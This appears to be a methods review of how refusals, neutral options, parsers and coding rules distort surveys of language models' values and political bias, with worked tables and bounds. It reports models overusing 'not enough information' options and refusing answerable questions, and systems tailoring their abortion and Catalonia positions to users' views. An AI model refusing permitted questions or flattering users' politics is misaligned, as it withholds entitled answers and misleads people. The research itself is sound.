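The retrained models retained the knowledge needed to answer, but had learned to choose an option that let them avoid answering whenever the list contained one. Rath calls this option capture. It can also occur without such training. An unmodified model with 360 million parameters chose the avoidance option on 93% of questions in a harder science test and 52% in a test of common sense.

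In a value survey, a model like this would give neutral answers at a very high rate, and a reader might conclude that it had no firm values. Rath tested models with at most 3.8 billion parameters, so the results don't show that option capture explains the neutrality of the larger models in *Mind the Gap*. But several of the most neutral models in *Mind the Gap* were also fairly small.

Rath also found that some refusals were unstable. One small model gave stereotyped answers to 27% of the ambiguous questions that it declined to answer in another run. For two models that declined more reliably, the figure was below 1%. Mahajan and colleagues point out that their rankings are very stable across identical runs because they generated responses at temperature zero, but that setting also hides how close a model came to choosing a side.

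Larger models can overuse such an option as well. Hosseini, Khanna and Wang (2026), in *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models*, gave four models lists of someone else's preferences and asked what followed from them. In one task, the list contained 150 comparisons between pairs of items, and the model had to work out whether one item ranked above another. Sometimes a chain of comparisons settled the question, and sometimes nothing connected the two items. These are the shares of correct answers in free text and with a list of options that included "not enough information to decide":

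| Model | No answer follows, free text | No answer follows, option listed | An answer follows, free text | An answer follows, option listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0% | 100% | 100% | 33% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 23% | 10% |

Given the option, Claude stopped making up answers to questions that had none, but it also stopped answering most of the questions it could work out. Only Gemini improved on the first kind of question without getting worse on the second. With 30 questions per condition, the other two models' small declines could be due to chance, but Claude's is far too large for that.

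The effect depends on the task and perhaps on the wording. Hosseini and colleagues offered "none of the above" as an option when models had to choose a valid allocation. No model selected it when a valid allocation was listed. When none was valid, three models selected it 56% to 61% of the time, and Claude selected it 3% of the time. Claude overused one kind of neutral option and almost never used another, so a neutrality rate measured with "it depends" may not apply to "equal" or "neither".

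When the "uncertain" option was removed, answers also shifted mostly towards "yes". One question asked whether an item was among a person's top choices when a tie made this impossible to say. With "uncertain" available, GPT-5.2 chose it 63% of the time and otherwise said yes. Without it, GPT-5.2 said yes 90% of the time and no 10%, but this version also asked the model to list the top choices first, so the option was not the only change. A forced choice doesn't necessarily split undecided answers evenly. In AIRiskDilemmas, "Action 1" always means doing what the question proposes and "Action 2" means not doing it. If undecided models lean towards one action, the values usually associated with that action will rise in the ranking.

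These tasks test reasoning about given information, and each question has a correct response, even if it is "not enough information". A choice between privacy and care has no correct response, so the error rates can't be used to correct a neutrality rate. They do show that adding an option can lead a model to choose it on questions it would otherwise have answered correctly.

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2025), which is much closer to a value survey, found the opposite. It asked models which of two patients should receive a kidney, based on age, drinking habits and number of dependents, and then added the option of flipping a coin. People chose the coin at a fairly steady rate across the pairs of patients, but the models hardly used it. Claude 3.5 Haiku used it most, though still substantially less than people did. The study also tried replacing the coin flip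 with "both patients deserve the kidney", "neither patient deserves the kidney", "both patients are too similar" or "I need more information". The wording affected Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash somewhat, but the models rarely chose any of the four.

"I need more information" is close in meaning to "it depends", so the option's wording probably doesn't explain the contrast with *Mind the Gap*. The amount of detail in the questions might explain it. The kidney question describes two particular patients, while a general question about privacy and care leaves out the details that would decide a real case, which makes "it depends" a sensible answer. But this can't be the whole explanation, because many models in *Mind the Gap* were also neutral in the detailed dilemmas. The two studies also used largely different models and instructions, and nobody seems to have given the same models both tasks.

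Dickerson and colleagues also trained four open models on human decisions that included coin flips. The models began to choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips were in cases where the human participant had picked a patient, and they did not choose it in more than 75% of the cases where the participant had. A model's overall rate of neutral answers can therefore be plausible even if it is neutral on different questions than people are.

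Value surveys could include questions with an obvious answer to check whether a model chooses "it depends" just because it is offered. MoralChoice's clear-cut dilemmas would work if "it depends" were added to the two actions. If a model chooses "it depends" when asked whether to slow down for a pedestrian, it is probably doing so because the option is there, and its neutral answers to harder questions would then be weak evidence that it is undecided.

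## Refusals counted as missing, as neutral or as an outcome

A model that picks "it depends" from a list has given a permitted answer. When it declines in its own words, researchers have to decide whether to treat the reply as missing data, give it the neutral score, or report it as a result in its own right. Timoneda did all three with the same conversations, so the audit shows how much the choice matters.

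### Six systems, five topics and two judges

The audit covered Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. The topics were abortion, Catalan independence, climate change, Nazism and pineapple on pizza. In the abortion conversations, a scripted user sent seven messages that revealed one of five identities, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and then asked "So should abortion be legal?" Whatever the system replied, the user pressed twice more for a direct answer. In a sixth condition, the user revealed nothing before asking. Each condition had 50 conversations with three answers each, so every system gave 150 answers per condition and 900 in total.

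Two judge models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, first classified each answer as a position or a refusal. An answer counted as a position if it presented a view as the system's own. "I think both sides have real merit" is a position by this rule, while a list of each side's arguments with no view attached is a refusal. The judges then scored the positions from 0 (abortion should be illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

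The two judges agreed on the label for 93.9% of answers, and Timoneda excluded the rest. The judges' scores for the same answer correlated at 0.92. Because both judges were also among the systems tested, Timoneda recalculated the results with each judge alone, and the main findings held.

The check against human coding is weaker. Timoneda had hand-scored 700 answers from a pilot with an earlier GPT release. The judges excluded 555 of them, nearly all as refusals, so the reported correlation with the human scores (0.74) is based on the other 145. The pilot system never produced an answer in favor of restricting abortion, so the check does not test how well the judges score conservative answers.

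The human scores for the 555 excluded answers were 5 in 347 cases, 6 in 203 and 7 in five. A human reader therefore saw a slight lean towards legality in more than a third of these replies, which the judges mostly coded as refusals. The average human score was 5.4, so scoring them all at 5 would have come fairly close to the human reading. But the human coding didn't label refusals, so it doesn't show how often a person would agree with the judges about what counts as one.

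On light-hearted questions, the judges disagreed over whether a playful non-answer expresses a view. When a user who had revealed nothing asked about pineapple on pizza, DeepSeek's refusal rate was 18% according to GPT-5.5 alone but 90% under the two-judge rule, because excluding the disputed replies left mostly refusals.

The judges also saw each answer without the conversation around it. When the user demanded a straight answer on whether Nazism was evil, most systems answered only "Yes". In many cases one judge scored this as 5 and the other as 0, although in context it was the strongest possible condemnation. After Timoneda rescored these replies as 10, Grok and Gemma no longer appeared to soften under pressure.

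### Who gets an answer on abortion

GPT refused only 7% of the abortion questions, while the other five systems refused between 76% and 100%. Timoneda sorts the systems by whom they answer and whether the answer depends on the user:

- GPT is an "engager". It answered nearly everyone and adapted to them, averaging 8.40 with strongly liberal users and 4.82 with strongly conservative ones.
- Gemma is an "abstainer", since it refused everyone.
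- Claude is a "selective abstainer", since it answered hardly anyone but strongly conservative users.
- DeepSeek, Grok and Mistral are "conditional engagers". They refused most questions, but their answers moved with the user. DeepSeek averaged 8.21 with strongly liberal users and 0.09 with strongly conservative ones. Grok averaged 4.05 and 0.07, and Mistral 8.35 and 6.65.

These labels apply to one topic at a time. On Catalan independence, Claude refused 96% of the questions regardless of the user's views, while DeepSeek refused 35%.

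Refusal rates also depend on how hard the user pushes. DeepSeek answered 19% of the time when first asked about Catalonia, but at least 95% of the time after each follow-up that pressed for an answer. These follow-ups work much like forced-choice prompts. An audit that stopped after the first question would have shown DeepSeek refusing most users.

A model that refuses a question may already have expressed an opinion to the user. In an exploratory analysis, the judges also scored the systems' replies to the user's opening statements about abortion. DeepSeek's replies to the last of these statements averaged 2.92 for strongly conservative users and 6.91 for strongly liberal ones. It then refused about three quarters of the direct questions. A survey that records only the replies to the direct questions would miss this difference.

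### Why different systems can share a mean of 5

Suppose three systems each answer equal numbers of liberal and conservative users on the abortion scale, and a refusal scores 5. The figures are invented.

| System | Liberal users | Conservative users | Mean, refusals scored at 5 | Mean, refusals missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everyone | Refusal | Refusal | 5 | None |
| Always gives a balanced answer | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
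| Agrees with each user | 9 | 1 | 5 | 5 |

All three systems look centrist when refusals are scored as 5, but only the second ever expresses a centrist view. The first expresses no view, and the third gives each group of users answers that match that group's views. Treating refusals as missing separates the first system from the other two. Researchers have to report scores for each group of users to distinguish the second from the third.

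The same problem appears in real data from two versions of Grok. Timoneda compared saved Grok 3 conversations from February 2026 with Grok 4.3 conversations from July. With refusals scored at 5, the averages on abortion were similar, at 5.10 and 4.72, even though the average for answers to strongly liberal users fell from 9.24 to 4.41. The share of answers to strongly conservative users that took a position rose from 1% to 16%. Across all the answers that took a position, the averages calculated from the published counts are 5.7 for Grok 3 and 3.6 for Grok 4.3. GPT-5.5 was the only judge for this comparison, which uses 100 answers from Grok 3.

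### What scoring refusals at 5 does to the results

Timoneda measured how much each system adapted to its users with a slope, the average change in score per step over the four steps from strongly conservative to strongly liberal users. Timoneda treated refusals as missing in the main analysis and repeated the analysis in an appendix with refusals scored as 5.

| System | Share of abortion questions refused | Slope, refusals missing | Slope, refusals scored at 5 |
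|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 7% | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Claude | 92% | 0.30 | 0.02 |
| Grok | 85% | 0.73 | 0.15 |
| DeepSeek | 76% | 1.53 | 0.36 |
| Mistral | 78% | 0.43 | 0.20 |
| Gemma | 100% | None | None |

The change follows from a simple formula. If a system answers a share $q$ of a group's questions with an average score of $m$, scoring the refusals at 5 gives the group an average of

$$5 + q\,(m - 5)$$

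DeepSeek took a position in 26% of its answers to strongly liberal users and 16% of those to strongly conservative ones. Those answers averaged 8.21 and 0.09, so the formula gives about 5.8 and 4.2. The gap between the two groups shrinks from 8.1 points to 1.6 because most answers in both groups are now counted as 5s.

On climate change, the same rule makes a system look more accommodating. When Gemma took a position, it nearly always followed the scientific consensus, which scores 10, but it took one in only about half of its answers to climate sceptics. Its slope rises from 0.20 to 0.69 when refusals score 5. A 5 means treating the science and the doubts about it as equally credible, which Gemma hadn't done. The slope rises because of whom Gemma answers, not because of what it says about the climate.

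For Grok on Catalan independence, the slope is 0.46 when refusals are counted as missing and 0.47 when they are counted as neutral, but the two slopes measure different things. Grok's answers favoured Spanish unity whoever asked, and the first slope measures small shifts within that position. The second slope comes mostly from how often Grok took a position. It did so in 56% of its answers to strongly unionist users and 5% of those to strongly pro-independence users, so the pro-independence users got far more neutral scores of 5. A result can therefore hold under both coding rules for unrelated reasons.

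### Worst-case bounds

Treating refusals as missing and scoring them at 5 both assume something about how the system would have answered. Worst-case bounds avoid such assumptions by considering every possible answer. In the opening example, the bounds on agreement are 30% to 90% for model A, which had 60 non-answers in 100, and 58% to 68% for model B, which had 10.

Each range is as wide as that model's share of non-answers. Since B's range lies inside A's, we can't tell from the data which model would agree more often if both always answered. A's agreement rate could be anywhere from 38 percentage points below B's to 32 above it.

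On a 0–10 scale, a group's average must lie between $qm$, if every missing answer would have been a 0, and $qm + 10(1-q)$, if every one would have been a 10. Here $q$ is the share of answers given and $m$ is their mean. For DeepSeek on abortion, the range is roughly 2.1 to 9.5 for strongly liberal users and 0 to 8.4 for strongly conservative ones. The answers DeepSeek gave differ by 8.1 between the groups, but with the missing answers included, the difference could be anywhere from −6.3 to 9.5.

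The lower end assumes that DeepSeek would have told every liberal it refused to answer that abortion should always be illegal, and every conservative it refused to answer that abortion should always be legal. Nothing in its actual answers suggests this. A finding that holds even under such an extreme assumption is very secure, and the slopes for GPT on both contested topics and for DeepSeek on Catalonia do hold. For systems that refuse three quarters of the questions, the test is too strict to distinguish a real pattern from chance.

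### Lee bounds

In a 2009 paper on job training and wages, the economist David Lee published a narrower kind of bounds. Researchers can compare wages only among people who have a job, and training may change who has one. Similarly, the auditors can compare positions only when a system takes one, and the user's identity may change how often it does.

Suppose a system has 50 conversations with liberal users and 50 with conservative ones. It gives the liberals ten answers, scored 5, 6, 7, 7, 8, 8, 9, 9, 10 and 10, and the conservatives six answers that average 2. The raw difference is 7.9 − 2 = 5.9. The calculation of the Lee bounds then goes as follows:

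1. Assume that changing a user from conservative to liberal can only add answers. Any conversation that gets an answer with a conservative user would also get one with a liberal user.
2. Under this assumption, the six answers to conservatives all come from conversations that would get an answer either way. The ten answers to liberals contain six of the same kind and four extra ones.
3. Calculate the share of extra answers, where $q_{\text{high}}$ and $q_{\text{low}}$ are the larger and smaller shares answered. Here it is (0.20 − 0.12)/0.20, or 40%.

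$$\text{share to remove} = \frac{q_{\text{high}} - q_{\text{low}}}{q_{\text{high}}}$$

4. Nobody knows which four answers are the extra ones, so try both extremes. Removing the four highest leaves an average of 6.8, and removing the four lowest leaves 9.0.
5. Subtract the conservatives' average of 2 from each. The difference lies between 4.8 and 7.0.

Worst-case bounds for the same data run from −7.5 to 9.3. The Lee bounds are much narrower because they rely on an assumption about which conversations get an answer and cover only those that would get one either way.

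These are the audit's results for the difference between strongly liberal and strongly conservative users on abortion, and between strongly pro-independence and strongly unionist users on Catalonia. A positive number means the system adapts to the user.

| Topic and system | Answered, liberal or pro-independence | Answered, conservative or unionist | Share removed | Lee bounds | Worst-case bounds |
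|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, GPT | 90% | 76% | 15% | 3.53 to 3.66 | 1.47 to 4.89 |
| Abortion, Claude | 5% | 35% | 86% | −0.43 to 4.57 | −7.95 to 8.13 |
| Abortion, Grok | 24% | 14% | 42% | 3.32 to 4.61 | −7.67 to 8.58 |
| Abortion, DeepSeek | 26% | 16% | 40% | 7.77 to 8.39 | −6.26 to 9.51 |
| Abortion, Mistral | 31% | 9% | 70% | 1.15 to 2.19 | −7.11 to 8.88 |
| Catalonia, GPT | 100% | 99% | 1% | 4.14 to 4.16 | 4.10 to 4.17 |
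| Catalonia, Grok | 5% | 56% | 91% | −0.93 to 1.43 | −5.09 to 8.84 |
| Catalonia, DeepSeek | 68% | 71% | 4% | 8.03 to 8.14 | 2.46 to 8.64 |
| Catalonia, Mistral | 24% | 17% | 27% | 4.10 to 4.71 | −7.01 to 8.87 |

The Lee bounds include zero only for Claude on abortion and Grok on Catalonia. Both systems answered users on one side far more often than users on the other, so the method removes most of the answers given to the first group. In these two cases, the data clearly show which side the system answers more often, but not whether its position depends on the user. Mistral's result on abortion is also fragile, since the lower limit of its 95% confidence interval is 0.02.

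The bounds depend on the assumption that changing the user's identity only adds answers or only removes them. Timoneda's evidence for this is that systems answered one side more often than the other, but that shows only the net effect. If the change added 20 answers and removed 10, the totals would look the same as if it had only added 10. Grok's results are a reason to doubt the assumption, because its willingness to answer doesn't rise or fall steadily from liberal to conservative users. By GPT-5.5's labels, Grok answered 29% of abortion questions for strongly liberal users, 15% for moderately liberal ones, 7% for undecided ones, 33% for moderately conservative ones and 16% for strongly conservative ones.

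The assumption is also harder to interpret for a chatbot than for a job seeker. A person who finds work without training would plausibly also find it with training. But the 50 conversations in one condition of the audit use the same script and differ mainly because the system samples its words at random, so it is unclear what it means to say that a particular conversation "would have got an answer" if the user had been different.

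### Refusals that disappear before scoring

Refusals remain in the audit's data, but researchers who test models for bias against groups of people often delete them before scoring, because a two-word refusal contains little text to score. Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Scored*, examined what these deletions remove.

One study tested three small open models, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. The prompts described an American or a North Korean with a current or past mental health condition. One set of prompts asked how the model would feel about situations such as renting the person a room. The other asked what should be done about matters such as housing assistance. The models gave 360 responses to each set.

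| Llama 3.1 8B | North Korean prompts refused | American prompts refused | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| How would you feel? | 43 of 60 | 20 of 60 | 2.15 |
| What should be done? | 58 of 60 | 33 of 60 | 1.76 |

Gemma and Mistral refused nothing. If the researchers had deleted the refusals and scored the rest, this difference would have vanished from their results.

The filter also nearly hid this difference because it searched for phrases such as "I can't" with a straight apostrophe. Twenty of Llama's refusals in the second set used a curly apostrophe, so the filter treated them as ordinary answers. All 20 were responses to North Korean prompts. Without them, the count is 38 against 33, and the ratio falls from 1.76 to 1.15. If the filter had missed the same proportion of refusals in both groups, the ratio would have stayed the same.

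The search also flagged some substantive answers as refusals because they contained one of the phrases. A hand check of the 67 responses flagged in the first set found four such answers, all again about North Koreans. Counting them as refusals would have raised the ratio from 2.15 to 2.25. Kashif and colleagues searched the unflagged responses for other refusal phrasings and found none, but they didn't estimate from a random sample how many refusals the filter missed.

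The study shows that a filter can hide a large difference, but it does not show how common such differences are. Only one model refused, and it is small. The nationality comparison is also ambiguous, because Llama may have been reacting to sanctions on North Korea rather than to its people.

### Why scoring one response at a time misses the difference

Keeping the refusals doesn't solve the problem by itself. Kashif and colleagues scored them for bias with seven instruments: two lists of biased or hurtful words, a classifier for toxic comments, and four judge models. Each instrument scores one response at a time. "I can't assist with that request" contains no insult or stereotype, and the text is the same whichever nationality the prompt mentioned. The unequal treatment is in how often each group gets that reply, which can't be measured from a single reply.

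If an instrument rates refusals as unbiased, including them even makes the group that is refused more often look better treated. Suppose a judge flags 40% of a model's answers about North Koreans and 20% of its answers about Americans, but never flags a refusal. If the model refuses 72% of the prompts about North Koreans and 33% of those about Americans, as Llama roughly did in the first set, the judge flags 11% of all responses about North Koreans and 13% of those about Americans. North Koreans then appear slightly better treated, although they get worse answers and more refusals.

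The actual changes were smaller but mostly in the same direction. In the first set, the Llama judge flagged answers about North Koreans 2.38 times as often as answers about Americans, and 2.03 times as often once refusals were included. For the Mistral judge, the ratio fell from 4.96 to 3.78. Two Gemma judges flagged most responses of any kind, so their ratios stayed close to 1.

One word list, HurtLex, did seem to detect the difference, mostly because the software had split "can't" into "can" and "t", and "can" is an entry in HurtLex. Including refusals raised its ratio in the second set from 0.92 to 1.50. Without the entry for "can", the ratio was 0.97.

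Kashif and colleagues conclude that no instrument that assesses one response at a time can detect a difference in refusals between groups, however accurate it becomes. This needs qualifying, because their own refusal filter also assesses one response at a time. It reveals the difference because it labels refusals separately, so the researchers can count them for each group. The bias instruments fail because their score mixes refusals with polite answers.

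Another option is to show the judge both responses. In *Poli-Bias*, Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026) gave models legal questions about invented conflicts between two countries and swapped which country was the aggressor and which was the victim. The judge counted a refusal for only one country as unequal treatment. They also reported scores for the pairs in which the model engaged with both versions, which separates bias in the models' legal analysis from unequal refusals. For some models, much of the difference in treatment came from declining the task or rejecting its premise for only one country.

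### Disclaimers followed by an answer

Some responses begin like a refusal but then answer the question. In the first set of Kashif and colleagues, 28 responses about Americans and 8 about North Koreans opened with a statement that the model was only an AI and then gave an answer. The category a study puts them in has a large effect on its result:

| All three models, first set | North Korean, of 180 | American, of 180 | Ratio |
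|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals only | 43 | 20 | 2.15 |
| Refusals and disclaimers together | 51 | 48 | 1.06 |
| Disclaimers only | 8 | 28 | 0.29 |

Counting disclaimers as refusals would almost eliminate the difference in refusal rates between the nationalities. Counting them as ordinary answers preserves that difference but hides that disclaimers were more common in responses about Americans. Kashif and colleagues therefore recommend a third category for disclaimers.

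Counting refusals separately also helps to explain the pattern. When Llama answered, it used disclaimers at similar rates for both groups (18 of 40 answers about Americans and 7 of 17 about North Koreans). It produced fewer disclaimers about North Koreans mainly because it refused most of those prompts. Gemma and Mistral never refused, but they used a disclaimer in 10 of 120 responses about Americans and only 1 of 120 about North Koreans. That difference is uncertain because there are so few cases.

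### Which rule suits which question

| Coding rule | Question it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Treat refusals as missing | Which side does the system take when it takes one? | The answers may come from unusual questions or users |
| Score refusals at the midpoint | How slanted is the average reply, if readers take a refusal as neutral? | Refusing looks the same as holding a moderate view |
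| Count refusals as failures | How often does the user get a usable answer? | A refusal looks the same as a wrong answer or a disagreement |
| Report refusals as an outcome | Whom does the system answer, and on what? | It gives no single score for ranking systems |
| Calculate bounds | What could the system's position be if it always answered? | The range is often too wide to be useful |

The best argument for treating refusals as missing is that every score then describes a position the system took. Timoneda chose this approach for the main analysis because declining to judge between two sides isn't the same as holding a moderate view. The drawback is that different systems' averages can come from different kinds of conversations. Claude's average on abortion mostly describes conversations with strong conservatives, while GPT's describes conversations with everyone.

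Midpoint scoring keeps all the replies, so every system has the same denominator. It also makes some sense from the reader's side, since someone who reads the arguments for both sides may well come away with a balanced impression. According to Timoneda, developers evaluate such replies this way. But midpoint scoring assumes that the midpoint is neutral, which is reasonable for abortion and much less so for climate change, where the midpoint is itself a controversial claim.

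Counting refusals as failures suits tasks where the user needs an answer, such as the voting predictions that Ahnert and colleagues tested. In an opinion survey, the same method counts refusals as disagreements.

Researchers who report refusals as an outcome don't have to guess what the system would have said. In an earlier example, *CIVICS*, Pistilli, Leidinger and colleagues (2024) collected 699 statements on topics such as immigration and LGBTQI rights from official and other authoritative sources in five languages. They asked chat models whether each statement was true and had a judge model rate the replies from 1 (strong disagreement) to 5 (strong agreement), with refusal as a sixth option. Refusal rates differed between models and were higher for statements in English, including translated ones. If the researchers had scored refusals as 3, the higher refusal rates in English would have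 made the models look more neutral in that language.

Another advantage of separate counts is that readers can convert them into the other scores. If a study reports agreements, disagreements and refusals for each group, a reader can drop the refusals, give them a midpoint score or calculate worst-case bounds. Readers can't recover the counts from a single average.

Researchers must decide how to classify hedged replies before they can apply any of these rules. Pistilli and colleagues point out that a neutral reply may reflect a lack of information, a refusal on safety grounds or a view that the answer depends on the context. A reply that abortion should be legal with a time limit takes a position, and its reservations can move the score towards the middle. Replies that call the question balanced are harder to classify. In Timoneda's audit, such a reply on abortion scores 5 if the judges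 think the system presented that balance as its own view, and counts as a refusal if they don't.

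## What a study has to publish so that others can recompute its result

Readers need the model's replies to check the parser, and counts of each kind of answer aren't enough. Many early studies didn't even publish their prompts. In February 2024, Röttger and colleagues searched three databases and found 12 papers that had used the Political Compass Test on a language model. Ten of them used prompts meant to make the model choose one of the test's four options, and some described the prompt without quoting it.

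Eight of the 12 papers didn't report generation settings such as the temperature. Judging by their descriptions, six of those eight very likely used a default temperature above zero and asked each question only once, which makes the recorded answer partly random. Only three papers tested robustness other than by repeating the same prompts. One tried five versions of the test, including a negated one; another shuffled the statements 100 times; and the third paraphrased the prompt and the statements six ways each.

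A newer review, *Validating LLMs in social science* (Desai, Card and Jacobs, 2026), found similar gaps in the social sciences. It covered 2,143 papers from eight leading journals, 27 of which used a language model to produce measurements. Only four of the 27 explained how they turned the model's text into a number or category. One paper discarded data that had triggered a content filter, and another queried the model again until it returned a number. The review is only indirect evidence about surveys of models' own values, because 25 of the papers used models to label data and two used them to simulate survey respondents, but these papers also depend on a parser and a rule for refusals.

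### What each part lets a reader find

To recompute a result, others score the same replies again. To replicate it, they collect new ones. A study that allows both has to publish the following:

| Published material | Errors that a reader can find with it |
|---|---|
| Every prompt variant, word for word | An example answer that steers the model, or more pressure to choose on some models than on others |
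| Exact model version, dates and settings | Models compared at different temperatures, or an update halfway through data collection |
| Raw responses, with token probabilities if the study used them | Replies that were empty, cut off or misread, or option letters that held little of the probability |
| Parser code, or the judge model's version, prompt and labels | A disagreement counted as "agree", or a judge that had no "neither" option |
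| The hand-labelled sample | A parser that works well overall but badly on one model or on hedges |
| The coding rule, including all exclusions | A refusal counted as a disagreement, or a rank based on a handful of answers |
| Refusals, hedges and invalid responses by model and item | Models scored on different questions |

The raw responses are the most useful thing to publish, because readers can parse and label them again themselves. Without them, readers have to trust the study's own check of its parser. Desai and colleagues found hand-labelled samples as small as 50 out of 68,000 posts. Even if a parser gets all 50 right, its true error rate could plausibly be as high as 6%, or about 4,000 posts.

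A study should count invalid responses separately for each model, because an average can hide a parser's failure on one of them. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), which compares ways of reading answers in model tests, reports this breakdown for a parser based on text patterns. On an easy science test, the parser failed to read 98.7% of the replies from EuroLLM 1.7B but read nearly all the replies from the 9-billion-parameter version. The failure rate also depends on the questions. For a Llama 3 model with 3 billion parameters, it was 5.2% on the same test and 47.4% on the harder MMLU-Pro. Studies of bias between groups should also break the count down by group. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting each group's refusal rate before any filtering, because readers otherwise don't know how many responses a bias rate leaves out.

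Many researchers don't report the exact version of the model they used. *Reporting LLM Prompting in Automated Software Engineering* (2026) found that only 16.4% of the software engineering papers it reviewed did so. A label such as "GPT-3.5" didn't count, since it covers several models that can behave differently.

*A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science* (2026) covers some of the table. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues asked up to 80 experts to vote on possible items and kept the 14 that more than two thirds supported. These include the exact prompts, the model version, the settings and whether researchers share their scripts for calling the model. The checklist requires only a description of how replies were filtered or otherwise processed, and conversation transcripts are optional because too few experts supported requiring them. A value survey could therefore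 satisfy all 14 items without publishing enough for readers to recompute any of its scores.

### Why a description of the parser isn't enough

Röttger and colleagues describe their string-matching function by example. It accepts a reply that names exactly one option, such as "3) Agree", and rejects one that starts with "I'm sorry" or "I cannot". A reply such as "I cannot support this. 2) Disagree" would be valid under the first rule and invalid under the second. The code has to give one rule priority, but the description doesn't specify which.

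Röttger and colleagues released their response-parsing function, so readers can run it on replies that say "disagree" and see what it does. Someone who rewrote the function from its description could forget that "disagree" contains "agree" and reject every disagreement for naming two options.

A description also can't reveal an error that the researchers haven't noticed. Kashif and colleagues' original code missed 20 refusals because of a curly apostrophe. A description of the rule, such as "flag every reply containing 'I can't'", would have looked correct, but anyone with the code and the replies could have found the error.

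If a study uses a judge model instead of code to label replies, researchers should publish the judge's full prompt and exact version. They should also publish the label it gave each reply, because a company can change or withdraw the judge, just as it can the models being tested.

### How to report the range of ranks

Researchers can show how much a ranking depends on these choices by recomputing it for every combination of format, parser and coding rule and publishing the range of ranks. In the two-model example at the beginning, A had the higher agreement score under one of three coding rules, but all three used the same format and parser. The table below adds a forced-choice prompt and a judge model that assigns some hedges to the side they lean towards. The counts are agreements, disagreements and non-answers in 100 replies. The first row repeats the original example, and all the rows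 are invented.

| Format and parser | Model A | Model B | Non-answers dropped | Scored at the midpoint | Divided by all replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No forced-choice prompt, strict parser | 30 / 10 / 60 | 58 / 32 / 10 | A, 75.0% to 64.4% | B, 63% to 60% | B, 58% to 30% |
| No forced-choice prompt, judge model | 40 / 30 / 30 | 62 / 34 / 4 | B, 64.6% to 57.1% | B, 64% to 55% | B, 62% to 40% |
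| Forced-choice prompt, strict parser | 66 / 24 / 10 | 60 / 36 / 4 | A, 73.3% to 62.5% | A, 71% to 62% | A, 66% to 60% |
| Forced-choice prompt, judge model | 68 / 30 / 2 | 61 / 37 / 2 | A, 69.4% to 62.2% | A, 69% to 62% | A, 68% to 61% |

Each model ranks first in some analyses and second in others, so the results don't show that either agrees more in general. Model A agrees more often under every parser and coding rule when the prompt forces a choice. Without a forced choice, B agrees more often in all but one case, where the strict parser classifies 60 of A's responses as non-answers and the coding rule drops them.

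A leads in seven of the 12 cells, but that doesn't make it 58% likely that A is the more agreeable model, because the researchers decide which cells to include. If they added a second forced-choice prompt that gave the same results as the first, A would gain six more wins.

Parupudi (2026) published a grid of this kind for exam-style tests in *There Is No Neutral Harness*. Twelve open models answered the same 3,679 questions in 26 configurations, which varied the order of the options, the prompt format and whether the answer came from generated text or from the probability of each option. Four models came first in at least one configuration, and eight reached the top three. Mixtral 8x7b ranked 11th in Parupudi's reference configuration and first in another.

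The range of ranks alone would exaggerate how open the contest was. Two of the four winners won 24 of the 26 configurations between them, with median leads of 181.5 and 98.5 questions. The other two won one configuration each, by one question and by three. Studies should therefore publish the margins too. A count of wins would also be misleading. It would give the probability method very little weight, because 24 of the 26 configurations used generated text, yet the scoring method had a larger effect on which answers stayed correct than the prompt format or the order of the options.

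Results under different coding rules don't always cover the same questions. Abboud and colleagues warn that when they exclude refusals and rejected premises, their bias scores cover a different subset of questions for each model. Readers can use those scores to see how much the exclusion changes one model's result, but not to judge which model is more biased. A study that ranks models with refusals dropped also needs to publish a ranking limited to the questions every model answered. *Auditing Alignment Controllability in LLMs via Political Axes* (2026) presents two analyses side by side, one using only complete cases, instead of replacing refusals with forced choices.

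### Why a confidence interval doesn't include this variation

Many studies report a confidence interval based on repeated sampling. It shows how much a score would vary if the researchers collected new replies in the same way. It doesn't show how the score would change with a different format, parser or coding rule, because these stay the same in every sample.

Let $\theta_c$ be the score that a model would get with unlimited replies under combination $c$ of format, parser and rule. With $n$ replies, the estimate is

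$$\hat\theta_c = \theta_c + \varepsilon, \qquad \mathrm{SD}(\varepsilon) \approx \frac{\sigma_c}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the sampling error and $\sigma_c$ measures how much individual replies vary. More replies make $\varepsilon$ smaller, but they don't bring the values of $\theta_c$ for different combinations any closer together.

Suppose the researchers collect 10,000 replies from each model instead of 100, and the shares stay the same as in the first row of the table. They can then correctly calculate two conflicting 95% intervals from the same replies. A leads by 8.9 to 12.2 percentage points if they drop the non-answers, and B leads by 26.7 to 29.3 points if they divide by all replies.

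Parupudi's results are an extreme case. The score of Google's Gemma 4 31B ranged from 31% to 89% between configurations, even though all models ran at temperature zero. Repeating a run at that temperature should give the same answers, so an interval based on repeated sampling would have almost no width.

### What three releases contain

Software can do much of the work of building such a grid. Kreutner and colleagues released QSTN under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use and modify it. Researchers can independently change the presentation, the wording, the option labels and order, the answer collection method and the parser. A basic run takes three function calls, and a web interface requires no programming.

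These variations are worth running because when members of the same team reversed the answer options, only 50% of Llama 3.3 70B's answers and 8% of Llama 3.1 8B's were fully robust to the change. QSTN's pipeline ends with the parsed answers, so researchers still have to vary the coding rule themselves. Others can recompute a study that uses QSTN only if the researchers publish the software's output.

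OpenAI and Anthropic have both described how they test their models for political bias, but they released very different amounts of material. OpenAI published *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* in October 2025. Anthropic published *Measuring political bias in Claude* in November 2025 and also set up a public repository, *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
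|---|---|---|
| Test | About 500 questions, covering 100 topics from five political angles | 1,350 pairs of requests from opposing sides, covering 150 topics |
| Main judge model | GPT-5 thinking | Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Refusals | One of five kinds of bias in a combined score, if the refusal has no valid justification | A separate rate |
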